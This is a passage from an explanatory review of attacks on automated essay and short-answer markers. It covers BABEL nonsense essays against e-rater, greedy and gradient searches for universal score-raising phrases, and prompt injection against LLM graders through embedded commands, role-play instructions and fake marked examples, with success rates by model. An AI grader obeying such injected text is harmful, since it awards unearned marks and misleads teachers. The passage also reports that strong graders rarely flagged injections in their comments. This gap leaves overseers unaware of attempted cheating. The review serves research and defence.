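Les Perelman, a retired director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been criticising e-rater for years. In one early test, he answered a question about high tuition fees by blaming greedy teaching assistants, who he said received private jets and film roles. Time reported that the essay got the highest possible score. E-rater did not check facts, so a false example could raise the score as much as a true one.

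In 2014, Perelman and three students from MIT and Harvard created the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. A user enters one to three keywords, and the program produces a meaningless essay in mostly grammatical English. One sentence reads: "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The team based the design largely on ETS's published description of e-rater's features and needed only four weekly meetings to finish it.

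BABEL essays got high scores from all four markers the team could access. A fifth company, Pearson, had already refused Perelman access to its marker because he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use ETS's practice website for the GRE, where he submitted 19 pairs of essays, each with an issue essay and an argument essay. BABEL normally writes about 500 words, so he made longer submissions by generating two essays from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random. The pairs' scores ranged from 4 on both essays to 6 on both. Of the 38 essays, 16 got a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long.

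Length clearly had a large effect on these results. Perelman mentions that Mark Shermis, a strong supporter of automated scoring, tested the opposite case by running the Gettysburg Address through several early markers. Lincoln's speech, at 271 words, got only 2s and 3s.

The nonsense essays are not an exact model of what a candidate could do. GRE candidates had 30 minutes for each essay, so a 950-word answer would require typing about 32 words a minute without pausing to think. But Perelman intended BABEL as an extreme example, not a cheating tool. He wanted to show that e-rater measured only stand-ins for good writing, and that students could learn to supply them. He also argued that this would harm teaching. If software rewards long words and padded sentences, teachers have a reason to encourage them, although most guides to good English advise the opposite.

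Australia had planned to introduce automated marking fully in its national school writing tests by 2020, but postponed it indefinitely after a wider campaign against the technology. A teachers' union later honoured Perelman for helping to persuade education ministers to postpone it.

### Human readers as a safeguard

ETS had conceded years earlier, in *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005), that nonsense could fool e-rater. But Monaghan and Bridgeman wrote that critics had assumed no human would read the essay, and they proposed using e-rater only to check one person's mark. That mark stands if e-rater agrees. If the two differ, a second person reads the essay, and the final mark comes entirely from people.

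A nonsense essay that got a 1 from the human reader and a 6 from e-rater would go to a second human reader, who would presumably also give it a very low mark, so the attack on e-rater would backfire.

Monaghan and Bridgeman tested several arrangements on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. They used the marks from one sitting to predict the result of the other, which was based entirely on human marks. The table gives the share of predictions within half a point.

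| Who marked each essay | Within half a point |
|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
| Two people | 76.6% |
| One person and e-rater, both counted | 77.7% |

With e-rater as a check, only about 15% of essays needed a second reader, and the results were almost as good as with two readers for every essay. Counting e-rater's own mark gave slightly better results still. But these were ordinary essays, not ones written to fool the software, and counting its mark gives candidates a reason to fool it.

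ETS has described e-rater's role in GRE essay scoring in two ways. Wendler and Bridgeman wrote in 2014 that the scores came only from people, with e-rater as a check. On a web page for candidates that Perelman consulted in 2020, ETS said the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two closely agreed. If "closely" means within one point, a candidate who fooled e-rater could finish at most half a point above the human reader's mark. Even that small gain might matter to someone just below a university's minimum score. College Ave's *How is the GRE Scored?* (2026) still lists both human review and e-rater.

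The practice website, by contrast, gave customers an e-rater score directly. Perelman's 6s therefore came from the software alone, and a GRE candidate might not have received the same scores for the same essays.

### The BABEL filter

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, also argued that students were unlikely to write such incoherent text in an exam, and they built a filter to detect it. To build it, they generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from three high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5, and its existing flags caught none of them. This was much stronger evidence of the problem than Perelman's 38 essays. A 2016 version gave many of the generated essays a 3, but Cahill and colleagues acknowledged that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

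The filter uses the same features that e-rater uses for marking. BABEL fills its essays with such rare words that their vocabulary scores did not overlap with those of genuine essays. E-rater's formula counted rare words in an essay's favour, however many there were. The filter is instead trained to recognise combinations of feature values that are typical of BABEL. It consists of many decision trees, each of which classifies the essay as genuine or generated, and the filter uses the majority result.

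Cahill and colleagues trained the filter on about 165,000 essays and tested it on another 41,260, roughly half of them from BABEL. It classified every one correctly. They then ran it on 434,656 real exam essays to see how often it would wrongly flag honest candidates' essays. The paper's abstract gives 76 flagged essays, but the figures for the five writing tasks add up to 90, or about one in 4,800. Human readers had given 89 of those a 1 or judged them unmarkable, and had given the other a 2. So the filter would have done almost no harm to honest candidates, especially since a flag in a high-stakes test only sends the essay to another reader.

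The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the filter would work on other nonsense essays, because the training and test essays came from the same generator. NIST's morph detectors also did extremely well on morphs made with familiar software, but much worse on morphs from other programs. Cahill and colleagues did not test the filter on a different generator or on human-written nonsense. They acknowledged that an essay with some nonsense among reasonable text would be harder to detect.

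The researchers also tried a more general approach that doesn't depend on rare words. Words in a sensible essay tend to have related meanings, so they measured how similar an essay's words were. They represented each word by an embedding of 300 numbers and averaged the cosine similarity, the measure that face matchers use, over every pair of words, leaving out very common ones such as "the".

On an opinion task from the English-language test, BABEL's essays averaged 0.093 on this measure of coherence and real candidates' essays averaged 0.132, with very little overlap. On a task that asked candidates to compare two sources, real essays averaged only 0.103, and many scored no higher than BABEL's. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the nonsense on that task would also flag many honest candidates.

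### Perelman's answer

Perelman replied in 2020 that the filter solved a problem that did not exist, because no candidate could use BABEL in an exam hall. Candidates could still memorise long words and pad their sentences, and he thought the filter would almost certainly miss essays written that way. He also pointed to ETS's own results, in which even the newer e-rater gave a 5 to almost all the nonsense essays on the comparison task. A flag that removes such essays does not make the underlying score more sensible.

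The last point is correct, and Cahill and colleagues largely agreed that e-rater needed better measures of meaning. But Perelman's first point also weakens his own evidence. If candidates can't produce BABEL essays in an exam, the scores of those essays don't show how many marks a candidate could gain by cheating.

ETS research on real candidates found that e-rater marked GRE issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human readers did, on average. The researchers suggested that coaching schools might be one reason, because they teach students to memorise long passages. A human reader may notice that such a passage doesn't quite fit the question, but e-rater would score it as fluent, well-organised prose. The BABEL filter would probably miss it too, because the passage makes sense.

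Coaching is one possible explanation for the gap for Chinese candidates. Another is that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors and gave too much credit for length, as later ETS work on differences between groups suggested. But ETS did take memorised answers seriously enough to write variants of its essay questions that required a more specific response. It also cited the gap as a reason to use e-rater only as a check on human marks.

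Perelman showed that e-rater could give top marks to meaningless text, and ETS confirmed this on a far larger scale. ETS made a good case that a human reader prevents most of the harm, and it showed that a filter can catch BABEL itself with very few false alarms. But by relying on human readers, ETS concedes Perelman's main point, that the software should not decide high-stakes marks by itself.

The size of the risk from coached candidates remains unclear. To measure it, researchers could teach a group of ordinary candidates to write for e-rater, give them the usual 30 minutes, and compare the change in their e-rater scores with the change in their human marks. Neither Perelman nor Cahill and colleagues did this. *Stumping e-rater* came closest, but its writers were mostly experts who had a description of the software.

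## Markers trained on human-marked answers

Perelman's team could design BABEL from ETS's published description of e-rater's features. A neural marker has no predefined list of features, because it learns its own from human-marked scripts. Developers who start from a language model such as BERT replace its last layer with one that outputs a mark, then train the model on the scripts.

This has made automated marks more accurate. *Psychometric Considerations When Using Deep Learning for Automated Scoring* (Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari, 2023) compares published results on the ASAP school essays. An open-source feature-based engine called EASE averaged a kappa of 0.70, human markers averaged 0.74 with each other, and a BERT marker averaged 0.76. Adding hand-built features to BERT raised this to 0.80. But nobody can trace how the learned features combine into a mark, so testers and attackers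 both have to change answers and see how the marks change.

### Searching among words

The tiny pixel changes that fool a face matcher have no equivalent in text. A network turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, but slightly changing those numbers almost never produces the embedding of a real word. Attackers therefore have to delete, swap, shuffle or append whole words or characters.

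Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, point out that attacks on other language software often try to preserve a text's meaning, for example by using near-synonyms. A right answer in different words is still right, so testing whether an automated marker rejects cheating requires answers that are definitely wrong.

A dishonest candidate would most like to have a universal phrase, a few words that raise the mark of any answer. Trying every possibility is out of the question, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 160 million billion four-word phrases. A greedy search avoids this by choosing one word at a time. The attacker collects *N* sample answers, adds the same word to the end of each and records the average mark. After doing this for every word in the vocabulary *V*, the attacker keeps the best one and repeats the process for the next position:

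$$w_k = \arg\max_{w \in V} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m\big(x_i + w_1 \ldots w_{k-1} + w\big)$$

Here *m* is the mark, *x*ᵢ is a sample answer, the plus signs mean adding words to the end, and *w*ₖ is the word chosen for position *k*.

Suppose the sample answers average 3.0 and the vocabulary has three words, A, B and C. Adding A gives an average of 3.2, B gives 3.1 and C gives 2.9, so the attacker keeps A. In the second round, AA gives 3.2, AB gives 3.3 and AC gives 3.6. The attacker keeps AC, even though C alone lowered the marks. But the attacker never tries CB, which might have given 4.0.

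*The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (Morley and Walland, 2025) describes a search of this kind against language models that rate summaries. The search needs only the marker's scores, but testing 20,000 words for each of four positions on 100 sample answers means scoring 8 million texts. No candidate could do that on a live exam, so the attacker would need a copy of the marker or a similar one.

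An attacker with white-box access can work much faster. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, start with a phrase that just repeats the word "the". For each position, they use the gradient to estimate how much every possible replacement would help:

$$\text{estimated change in loss} = (e' - e)^{T}\,\nabla_{e} L$$

The loss *L* measures how far the marks are from the ones the attacker wants, *e* is the embedding of the current word, and *e′* is the embedding of its replacement. The estimate is rough because replacing a word changes the embedding by a large amount, so the researchers test the most promising candidates on real essays. They also keep several partial phrases at each stage instead of one, which makes the search less likely to miss a good combination.

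### Two opposite failures

A marker is overstable if it ignores changes that should affect the mark, and oversensitive if it reacts strongly to changes that should hardly matter. If *h* is the mark that trained people would give, *x* the original answer and *x′* the altered one, then:

$$\text{overstable:}\quad |h(x') - h(x)| \text{ is large but } |m(x') - m(x)| \text{ is small}$$

$$\text{oversensitive:}\quad |h(x') - h(x)| \text{ is small but } |m(x') - m(x)| \text{ is large}$$

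Candidates would exploit overstable and oversensitive markers in different ways. They gain nothing by scrambling a good essay and getting the same mark, but with an overstable marker they may be able to write only the words that earn marks, without turning them into an argument. With an oversensitive marker, they could write an ordinary essay and add a phrase that someone else has found to raise the mark.

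The same marker can fail in both ways if its marks depend on a few words. Changing the other words then barely affects the mark, while adding a few influential ones changes it a lot.

Singla and colleagues looked for both failures in three neural markers, using about 100 essays for each of the eight ASAP questions. One marker was built on BERT. SkipFlow was designed to follow the flow of ideas through an essay, and the third, a memory network, compares each essay with stored examples of every mark. The markers' average kappas were between 0.74 and 0.78.

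The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that divides an essay's mark into contributions from each word. In one example essay, SkipFlow's mark came entirely from roughly the first 30% of the text, while BERT's came largely from special tokens that the software adds around the text.

They then deleted words, starting with those that contributed least. The BERT marker kept 95% of its original kappa with a quarter of the words gone. Deleting 40% of the words changed the memory network's scores by less than 1%. Deleting words in this order affects the scores as little as possible, and an earlier study that removed a similar number without regard to their contribution found that the same marker's scores fell by 20%. A candidate couldn't easily copy the method, because it requires access to the network, but the results show that much of each essay was irrelevant to the mark.

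Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT. Where a score changed, it was about as likely to rise as to fall. Shuffling individual words had similar effects. In one example, the researchers kept only the most influential 40% of an essay's words and put them in random order. The three markers gave the result 26, 15 and 5 out of 30, almost the same as the 25, 16 and 4 they had given the original. Their scores for the original also differed widely from one another, although their average kappas were similar.

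Two experienced raters compared a sample of the altered essays with the originals. They agreed that deletions, shuffling and added falsehoods should all lower the mark, often because they could no longer understand the text.

### A few words that raise the mark

To test for oversensitivity, Singla and colleagues searched for universal phrases of 3 to 20 words. They write that phrases of three or five words fooled the markers more than 95% of the time, but their detailed results vary much more than this suggests. The table gives the lowest and highest share of essays whose mark went up across the five questions they report.

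| Words added | SkipFlow | BERT marker | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43–100% | 46–89% | 41–89% |
| 5 | 44–100% | 49–90% | 43–96% |
| 10 | 55–100% | 55–91% | 59–99% |
| 20 | 67–100% | 61–95% | 71–100% |

The lowest figures all come from the question with the longest essays, where three words are a tiny part of the text. The percentages in the table count any rise in the mark, however small, and the table gives no figures for random words to compare them with. If random words raised the mark about half the time, a figure of 43% would be no evidence that the attack worked.

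One of the best phrases, three words long, raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one question, by half of the mark range on average. Many of the chosen words were rare in the training essays and had appeared mostly in essays with one particular mark. The marker had apparently learned to associate each word with its mark, although the word had nothing to do with quality.

Some phrases also worked on other questions. Singla and colleagues report that three-word phrases from one question raised 95% of marks on another, again by about half the range. Elsewhere, though, they put the share that transfers at about 80%. In these tests the markers for both questions had the same design. A candidate who didn't know which design an exam board used might do much worse.

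### A toolkit for testing markers

Developers can run a simpler set of tests without access to a marker's internals. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) introduces 15 of them. Eight add material, such as song lyrics, false statements or repeated sentences. Others delete sentences, damage the grammar, swap words for poorly chosen synonyms or shuffle the text. The last replaces the whole answer with a BABEL essay. Most tests change up to 25% of the essay, at the start, middle or end, as the tester chooses.

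The researchers tried these on about 2,600 ASAP answers and five markers, including the feature-based EASE. On average, EASE raised the marks of 82% of the altered answers, mostly by a small amount. A recurrent network, which processes the essay one word at a time, raised only 7%. When the researchers added text, this network lowered the mark in 91% of cases, by an average of 27% of the mark range. A memory network of the kind that Singla and colleagues also tested raised about half the marks and lowered the other half, often by a lot. It detected the changes but not whether they made the essay better or worse.

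Length explained part of the effect. Kabra and colleagues found that more answers gained marks when the added text made them longer than when the length stayed constant. The difference was 12 percentage points for text added at the start and 7 for text added at the end.

In a survey of 200 people, most lowered the mark after seeing the altered version. The share ranged from 69% for shuffled sentences to 92% for added song lyrics. The paper reports the participants' ages and education but not whether they were trained examiners. Their answers are enough to show that adding song lyrics doesn't improve an essay, but not to establish how many marks a candidate should lose.

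BABEL's nonsense essays still scored well with some of the markers. On a question marked out of 60, they averaged 53 from the BERT marker, 43 from EASE, 40 from the memory network, 34 from the recurrent network and 22 from SkipFlow. Kabra and colleagues conclude that markers give higher marks for obscure words. But Singla and colleagues found that rare words of the kind BABEL uses counted against an essay, while more common ones helped it. BABEL essays are also long and mostly grammatical, which could explain their marks equally well.

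### Short answers and speech

Short-answer questions require particular facts, which might make them harder to cheat on. Ding and colleagues tested this with 25,000 fake answers to ten questions in science and English. The crudest were strings of random letters. Others were words sampled from real answers, lists of relevant nouns, or correct answers with the words shuffled.

One of the two markers was an older type that used hand-built features, mainly short sequences of letters and words, and the other was a recurrent network. The network agreed better with human marks on real answers, with a kappa of 0.77 against 0.67, but it was easier to fool. On average, it gave zero marks to 53% of the fake answers, compared with 77% for the older marker. Any mark above zero counted as a successful attack, so some successes earned only partial credit.

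Each marker had one question on which it accepted more than 90% of the random strings. For the older type, this was a chemistry question, and the researchers traced the problem to pairs of letters such as "kg", which occur in correct answers. Developers include letter sequences so that a marker can recognise misspellings such as "bambboo".

Later attacks used more natural text. In 2020, Filighera and others found that certain unrelated words at the start of an answer could inflate its score, according to Lottridge and colleagues. In 2024, Filighera's team inserted adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers. Morley and Walland report that this reduced the accuracy of markers based on BERT and T5, another language model, by 10% to 22%. Silveira, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Transformers-Based Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, instead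 report that 8% to 22% of the wrong answers were then marked right. They add that people found the altered answers unnatural but not suspicious, which matters if an exam board relies on staff to spot cheating.

Willms and Pado (2022), in *A Transformer for SAG*, found that an even simpler trick, repeating a short answer once or twice, could deceive a marker built on a transformer, the type of network that includes BERT. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) trained medical short-answer markers to resist manipulation.

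In a spoken test, software transcribes what the candidate says, and a marker may then score the transcript. Raina, Gales and Knill (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Spoken Language Assessment Systems*, used a black-box attack to look for a single phrase that would raise any candidate's score if it appeared in the transcript. In a real test, the candidate would have to say the phrase aloud and the software would have to transcribe it correctly. They argue that deep networks may be more vulnerable because they work directly on the transcript, without features chosen by experts. Raina, Lu and Gales (2022), in *Grammatical Error Correction Systems for Automated Assessment*, asked whether universal attacks also work on grammar-correction software, which can assess a learner's grammar without an examiner.

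### ETS tests a modern marker

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), Ravindran and Choi of ETS tested whether a more accurate marker could still be fooled by simple tricks. They trained DeBERTa, an improved relative of BERT, on 15,528 argumentative essays by American school pupils aged roughly 11 to 18, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. On another 10,356 essays, it agreed with the human scores at a kappa of 0.87.

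They then altered every test essay in seven ways and recorded the average change in the marker's score:

| Change to the essay | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | −2.10 |
| Shuffle blocks of text | −0.06 |
| Add ten words typical of low-scoring essays | −0.13 |
| Add ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 |
| Add a paragraph of vague, fancy language | −0.05 |
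| Repeat the essay so that it appears twice | +0.93 |
| Repeat the essay so that it appears three times | +1.28 |

Repetition reliably raised scores. After rounding, nearly 80% of the doubled essays gained at least a point, including about 10% that gained two. Among tripled essays, about half gained one point and another 40% gained two.

Middling essays benefited most. Essays that human markers had given a 3 gained 0.99 points on average when doubled and 1.49 when tripled. Those that already had a 6 gained 0.27 and 0.01, since they had little or no room to rise. A weak candidate would therefore gain more than a strong one. Ravindran and Choi point out that many decisions depend on the middle of the scale.

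Writers in the *Stumping e-rater* study had already used the trick of repeating text on the older feature-based marker in 2001. Presumably few pupils in the training data had pasted in their essays twice, so the data did little to train the network to penalise repetition. It did contain many examples of longer essays getting higher marks.

The marker's scores did depend on word order within sentences. Shuffling all the words lowered an essay's score by 2.1 points on average, and by more than four for an essay with a 6. Singla and colleagues found something very different, so their description of neural markers as counting words regardless of order does not fit this newer one.

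The order of larger parts of the essay affected its marks much less, but the test may understate the effect. Ravindran and Choi shuffled pieces of text separated by line breaks, so an essay written as one block would not have changed. In essays that did change, each paragraph would still have made sense by itself.

Adding a paragraph of fancy language did not raise the marker's scores, and neither did adding words typical of good essays. Ravindran and Choi suggest that the network may have detected that the additions didn't fit the topic. But they tried only one such paragraph and a fixed number of words. They also chose the words by how often they occurred in good and bad essays, without searching for those that would raise this marker's scores most. Singla and colleagues' search method might have found a phrase that raised the scores.

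Ravindran and Choi call their study preliminary and acknowledge testing only one kind of model. They also concede that software can easily detect a duplicated essay. An exam board that checked for copied text, or had a person read each script, would stop this attack. The study matters because the marker failed one of the oldest and simplest tests despite its excellent agreement with human markers.

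### Comparing new markers with old ones

Lottridge and colleagues report an earlier comparison, from 2020, in which BERT markers were more likely than an older, feature-based engine to give undeserved marks to shuffled words, to on-topic nonsense written in complex language, and to essays that did not address the question. The BERT markers did better than the older engine on duplicated essays, although the ETS study might suggest the opposite.

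One possible reason is how much text each network can read. Markers built on BERT often have a limit of 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. On the ASAP question with the longest essays, 587 of the 723 essays exceed that limit. If the software cuts off everything beyond it, a second copy of a long essay has no effect. Ravindran and Choi's formula implies that their version of DeBERTa could read up to 12,276 tokens, about twice the length of their longest essay repeated three times. This lets it mark a long essay properly, but also lets it read and reward every copy. The limit wouldn't explain a difference on short essays, and nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

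Most of these attacks came from researchers who knew how the markers worked. Silveira and colleagues instead imagined Brazilian school pupils who see only their scores, share tips and want to pass without writing an essay. To simulate what such pupils might learn, they trained a simple regression on 72 features and found that adjectives and adverbs were among the features that earned the most marks. They used these findings to write ten fake essays by hand, then submitted them to the regression, a BERT marker and a marker based on Microsoft's Phi-3 language model. They also tried Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had not been trained on marked essays for this task and was only asked to apply the exam's criteria.

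The exam is marked out of 1,000, and the researchers assumed that pupils would be happy with 600. The table shows four of the ten attacks.

| Fake essay | Regression | BERT | Phi-3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of adjectives | 800 | 360 | 240 | 640 |
| The same list in each of four paragraphs | 800 | 440 | 440 | 400 |
| One sentence full of adjectives, 40 times | 920 | 640 | 240 | 0 |
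| A generic conclusion, seven times | 800 | 800 | 560 | 160 |

The BERT marker rarely or never gave full marks for any of the exam's five criteria, so 800 was in practice its highest score. A pupil would have got that by copying out a stock conclusion seven times, without answering the question. This was in effect a transfer attack, since the researchers designed the essays using the regression model and the same essays then worked on BERT.

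These markers were weak, however, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.61 across the five criteria, far below the ETS marker's 0.87. No real pupils took part. The regression's high scores are also unsurprising, because the researchers had built the essays around its weights.

The four studies that compare older and newer markers do not agree on which are easier to fool:

| Study | Older marker | Neural markers | Result |
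|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Letter and word sequences | Recurrent network | The older marker rejected 77% of fake answers, the network 53% |
| Kabra and colleagues | EASE | Four networks | EASE raised the marks of 82% of altered answers, the best network 7% |
| Lottridge and colleagues | Feature-based engine | BERT | BERT was worse on shuffled, nonsensical and off-topic essays, but better on duplicates |
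| Silveira and colleagues | Regression on 72 features | BERT and Phi-3 | The regression gave every fake essay at least 800, BERT 360 to 800, and Phi-3 80 to 560 |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Ding and colleagues used gibberish and shuffled answers, which a marker can reject only if it can recognise a real answer. Most of the changes Kabra and colleagues made left the bulk of a genuine essay in place. Lottridge and colleagues note that vulnerability also depends on the exam question and on the features a marker uses. An exam board could not safely assume that replacing an old marker with a neural one would make its exams harder or easier to cheat.

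Gemini's results don't fit the pattern of either type. It gave its highest marks to the short lists of words and its lowest to the essays that repeated whole sentences, the reverse of what the BERT marker did. It would have passed a list of a dozen adjectives but given a low mark to an essay padded to suit a marker trained on human scores.

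## Language models that mark from a rubric

A teacher can set up a marker like the Gemini one in the Brazilian study by pasting a rubric and an answer into a general-purpose language model. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes such direct prompting by staff as currently the most common way these systems come to be used in marking. Direct prompting leaves the model open to prompt injection, for example when a student writes an instruction in the answer to award a particular mark.

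### One stream of text

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) used this approach on trial exam essays from two national year groups in Estonia. They sent each essay to the model once for each of the rubric's nine categories. Each request was a single text in two parts. The first part described the task, gave the question and explained what earned 0, 1, 2 or 3 marks in that category. The second part was the essay, enclosed in triple quotation marks.

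A language model processes the whole request as one sequence of words and parts of words. Only the surrounding text, such as quotation marks around the essay, indicates which words came from the exam board and which from the pupil, and a pupil can type quotation marks too. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so they may follow one that appears in the essay.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to create the weakness. In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added a role-play instruction to marking requests and tested it on two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. On the version without instruction training, the attack succeeded between 0.3% and 8% of the time, depending on the questions. On the version with it, the attack succeeded between 53% and 81% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because a model without instruction training may also be bad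 at giving marks.

Even a teacher's own instructions can greatly change a model's marks. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) added three sentences to the request, telling the model to mark harshly and never to give partial credit for work that did not run. On a computer-vision exam marked out of 35, the average error of 14 of the 17 open models rose to 8 marks or more, while two human graders differed by 2.61 on average. Three of the models gave almost everyone zero. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 also became less accurate, but their marks remained usable. On a second exam, the same sentences made seven of the 17 open models more accurate, because those models had been too generous without them.

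Universal phrases can raise a mark without instructing the model to do anything, unlike prompt injection. In 2024, Raina, Liusie and Gales used greedy search to find such phrases for language models that rate summaries. *GradingAttack* also includes a search for 20-token strings that push the model towards a chosen verdict. On the five sets of questions, the strings had average success rates of 15% to 28%, compared with 38% to 49% for the role-play instruction. The search needs the model's gradients, so a student could not run it on a commercial model.

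Cruder tricks may not work. Paper Notes' *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) summarises a study of language models that compare an answer with a reference solution. Padding the answer, giving several answers at once, or following the right answer with a contradiction did not raise the score, and often lowered it.

### Commands, disguises and false examples

Li, Filippov and colleagues at Michigan State University tested three kinds of prompt injection in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (2026). They imagined a student who submits an answer once, sees only the final mark, and doesn't know the questions, the rubric or the model in advance. Each attack therefore had to be universal.

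For the first kind, the researchers wrote five short commands by hand. Each targets a different part of the marking request: the rubric, the model answer, the question, the task itself or the role the model plays. None mentions the subject of the exam, so a student could memorise one and use it in any exam.

For the second kind, another language model wrote the command and revised it based on how much each attempt raised the marks that Gemini 3 Flash gave to a set of practice answers. These commands were generally less effective than those written by hand. The researchers suggest that a mark alone does not show why an attempt failed. Attacks on face matchers have worked much better with scores alone, but the attackers could calculate from each score how close a picture was to the target.

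The third kind contains 32 invented examples of marked answers instead of a command. Each answer gets full marks and a flattering justification, whatever its quality. The false examples imitate the few genuine ones that teachers often include in the request to show the model the standard they expect. One example in the paper is about 80 words long, so 32 would come to around 2,500 words. A student could easily paste that into an online assignment but could hardly write it out in an exam hall.

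Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, tried further disguises on a system that marks machine-learning assignments. These included a message implying that marking had already finished, a fake note from staff, invisible characters, and a self-assessment that repeated the rubric. The self-assessment is hard to classify as cheating, because some teachers ask students to explain how their work meets the criteria.

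Computer programs have more places to hide an instruction. In *The Compliance Paradox*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2026) put instructions in comments, variable names and code that never runs. The altered program behaves as before, so a test that only runs it would not detect the change, but a language model reads the whole text.

### Evidence that people try it

The best-known real cases come from scientific publishing. Journals and conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers, and some reviewers have a language model do it for them. In 2025, it emerged that some researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts to obtain favourable reviews. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) cites these cases as a reason to test language models that mark student work.

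The cases show that people will try prompt injection even when they have a professional reputation to lose, but not how common it is or whether the hidden text changed any decision. For some evidence from teaching, Hajizada and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chiang and others of a course with more than 1,000 students, in which a language model marked the assignments and prompt hacking was among the problems.

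Hidden instructions can change AI-written reviews under test conditions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that they clearly shifted the ratings from most of the models tested, but had little or no effect on two open models with 70 billion parameters, versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1. In tests on Gemini 3 Flash, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that the wording of the instruction mattered most and that repeating it did not steadily increase its effect. Some instructions also softened the written criticism, which would matter to a teacher who uses a model for feedback as well as marks.

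Hidden instructions can also be used to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. Search Engine Journal describes a July 2026 study in which Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin tested instructions that organisers could place in papers for this purpose. One instruction makes the model refuse the task, and another makes it add an invisible watermark to the review.

### How far the marks rise

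Karjus and colleagues tested a very simple attack, adding a one-sentence command to the end of each of 100 ninth-grade essays. GPT-4.1 marked the essays using a prompt with no protection against injection. Every essay gained at least 2 marks out of 27 compared with its mark without the command. The average gain was 6.43 marks and the largest was 16.

Across the whole ninth grade, GPT-4.1's ordinary marks averaged just under 18. The sentence therefore restored roughly 70% of the marks that a typical essay had lost. The model evidently followed the sentence in many of the nine categories but not all, because following it in all nine would have given every essay 27.

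Karjus and colleagues describe this as a small investigation, not a systematic analysis. It used one sentence and a model version from April 2025. But a teacher who wasn't thinking about attacks would probably write a similarly unprotected prompt.

Wanjura and colleagues, at the Wharton School, ran a much larger test of about 40,000 gradings. They used 72 papers by university students and 72 much longer research papers. The models marked them out of 10, and the researchers set the standard so that marks fell near the middle of the scale and had room to rise. Each paper had one unaltered version and six with either a one-sentence command or a long paragraph inserted at the beginning, middle or end. Each model marked every version ten times.

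The injections raised the marks from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by an average of about 2.6 percentage points, or a quarter of a mark out of 10. But a long command at the beginning or middle of a research paper raised Gemini 3 Pro's marks by more than 10 points. Marks from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 points.

The stronger models usually resisted the injection, but their comments mentioned it in only 1.4% of gradings. A teacher reading those comments would therefore rarely learn that a student had tried to cheat.

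The results from Michigan State look far worse. Li, Filippov and colleagues collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, chemistry, earth science and essay writing. They tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The mark rose 56.9% of the time, averaged over all the models, attacks and sets of questions.

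The effect varied widely between models. The handwritten commands raised every mark from Llama 3.1 8B, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale depending on the question set. They raised 84% to 91% of the marks from Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its mark less than 10% of the time for either kind of command, and in some of these tests it gave the altered answers lower marks on average.

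Claude Sonnet 4.6 was weaker against the false examples than against commands. The false examples raised its marks between 20% and 72% of the time. The researchers suggest that many commercial models have specific protection against well-known attacks. If so, that protection may work mainly against text that looks like a command, whereas the false examples look like ordinary material in a marking request. Testing the model with commands alone would have made it seem much safer than it was.

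### Why the two largest studies seem to disagree

A success rate of 56.9% and an average rise of 2.6 percentage points sound incompatible, but the two teams tested different things.

| | Michigan State | Wharton |
|---|---|---|
| Models behind the headline figure | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 |
| Attacks | Handwritten commands, machine-written commands, false examples | Short and long commands |
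| Work | Short answers, and essays of 150 to 550 words | Student papers and longer research papers |
| Headline measure | Share of marks that rose at all | Average change in the mark |

The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Wharton's headline figure covers three of the strongest models available at the time and leaves out GPT-4o mini. Michigan State's includes two open models small enough to run on a home computer and two cheaper commercial ones. The teams did not test any of the same models, but their results for similar models agree. Both found that Claude resisted simple commands and that at least some smaller models did not.

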